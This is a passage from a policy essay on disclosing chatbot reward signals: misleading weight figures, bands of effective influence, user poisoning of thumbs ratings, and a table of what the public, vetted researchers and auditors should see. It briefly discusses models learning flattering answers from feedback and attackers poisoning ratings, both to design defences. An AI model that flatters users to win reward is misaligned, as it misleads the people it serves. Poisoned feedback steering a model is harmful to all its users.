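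A reward model reveals less than the conversations used to train it, but someone with a copy of its parameters might still recover fragments of those conversations. A service that accepts a test answer and returns a single score would expose much less. It would also protect the developer's investment, particularly if it limited how many answers each researcher could submit. A few thousand matched pairs of answers are enough to test for flattery, but usually too few to build a good copy of the reward model.

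### Misleading precision

An exact figure can give readers false confidence. In the earlier hypothetical example with a thumbs signal and a primary signal, a newspaper could accurately report that the thumbs signal made up 10% of the total weight, even though it accounted for 53% of the combined effective influence.

A developer could publish a broad band for each signal's effective influence, such as under 5%, 5–20%, 20–50% or over 50% of the total, which would be more informative than its bare weight. In the example, the bare weight would put the signal in the 5–20% band, although its effective influence is over 50%. A band also suits the evidence better than an exact figure, because a signal's influence varies between prompts and over the course of training.

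Bands can hide important changes, however. A signal's influence could more than triple, from 6% to 19%, without leaving the 5–20% band. After an incident, the developer should also publish the direction and approximate size of any change. It could add the measured effect of removing the signal, such as the number of flattering answers per thousand with and without it. Readers can understand that result without knowing how the rewards combine.

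Disclosing more doesn't always make things clearer. Partnership on AI's *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* warns that companies could hide key information by disclosing a lot of less important material. OpenAI's seven-page GPT-5.2 summary covers the training data's languages, file types and web crawlers, but not how user feedback affected the model. A one-page list of reward signals would be more useful for that question than a ten-page summary.

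### Manipulation by users

People who know what a system rewards may try to exploit it. This is a serious concern on social media, where people benefit when their posts rank higher. Once they know that a reply counts far more than a like, they can write posts that provoke replies.

Chatbots differ because the model, not the user, writes the answers that are scored. A user who learns how much weight thumbs ratings carry can't use that to raise the score of their own writing. They can only submit ratings in the hope of changing how later versions answer everyone. Research on this kind of attack, known as poisoning, has shown that a small amount of deliberately misleading feedback can change what a model learns, so any developer that trains on users' ratings faces this risk.

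An attacker can try to manipulate the reward without knowing how much weight user feedback carries. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are visible, anyone can click them, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used these ratings as a reward signal. Knowing the exact weight might help an attacker judge whether the effort is worthwhile, which is a modest reason to publish a range instead. Knowing how the developer detects fake accounts and suspicious rating patterns would help an attacker most, so the developer should keep its detection rules from the public.

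Secrecy is also a poor substitute for defences against manipulation. A developer can limit how much each account's ratings count, compare ratings with annotators' judgements and test each new version for sudden changes in its answers on particular topics. If publishing a signal's name would make a chatbot easy to manipulate, the signal was probably too vulnerable already. An auditor can check whether these defences work without making them public.

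### Who should see what

Trade secrets and privacy justify withholding reward models and conversations from the public, but they don't justify hiding that a feedback signal exists. Vetted researchers could see more than the public but less than auditors, provided that an independent body approves them and they agree to protect what they see. The Digital Services Act already gives such researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. There would be more of them than auditors, and they could choose their own questions, so they might find problems that an auditor with a fixed assignment would miss.

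The table applies this reasoning to each item. If a developer withholds an item that the table marks for publication, the developer should say what it withheld and why, as California's law requires for redactions.

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | Auditors | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal names | Every signal, with what it measures and where it enters training | The same, with definitions of the labels | The same, with records that could reveal omissions | Names cost the developer little, and nobody can test for the effects of an unknown signal |
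| Sources | Broad categories, such as annotators, thumbs clicks or return visits | Sampling methods, and totals by topic and country | The full history of each dataset | Categories expose no user, while detailed histories may reveal suppliers and methods |
| Weight ranges | Bands of effective influence, and the size of any change after an incident | The same, by type of prompt | The calculations behind the bands | Bands are harder to misread than bare weights and reveal less to rivals |
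| Exact weights | Only for withdrawn versions whose settings are no longer in use | Under a confidentiality agreement, with the settings needed to interpret them | All versions, with training logs | Current recipes have commercial value, and weights alone can mislead |
| Reward models | Results of standard tests, such as scores for matched flattering and candid answers | A scoring service with a limit on use | The complete models | A rival could train on a released copy, but researchers can find biases from scores alone |
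| Click data | Totals, without very small groups | Analysis inside the developer's secure systems, with only statistics leaving | Samples of the original records, and the rules for detecting fake ratings | Conversations are private, and detection rules would help attackers |
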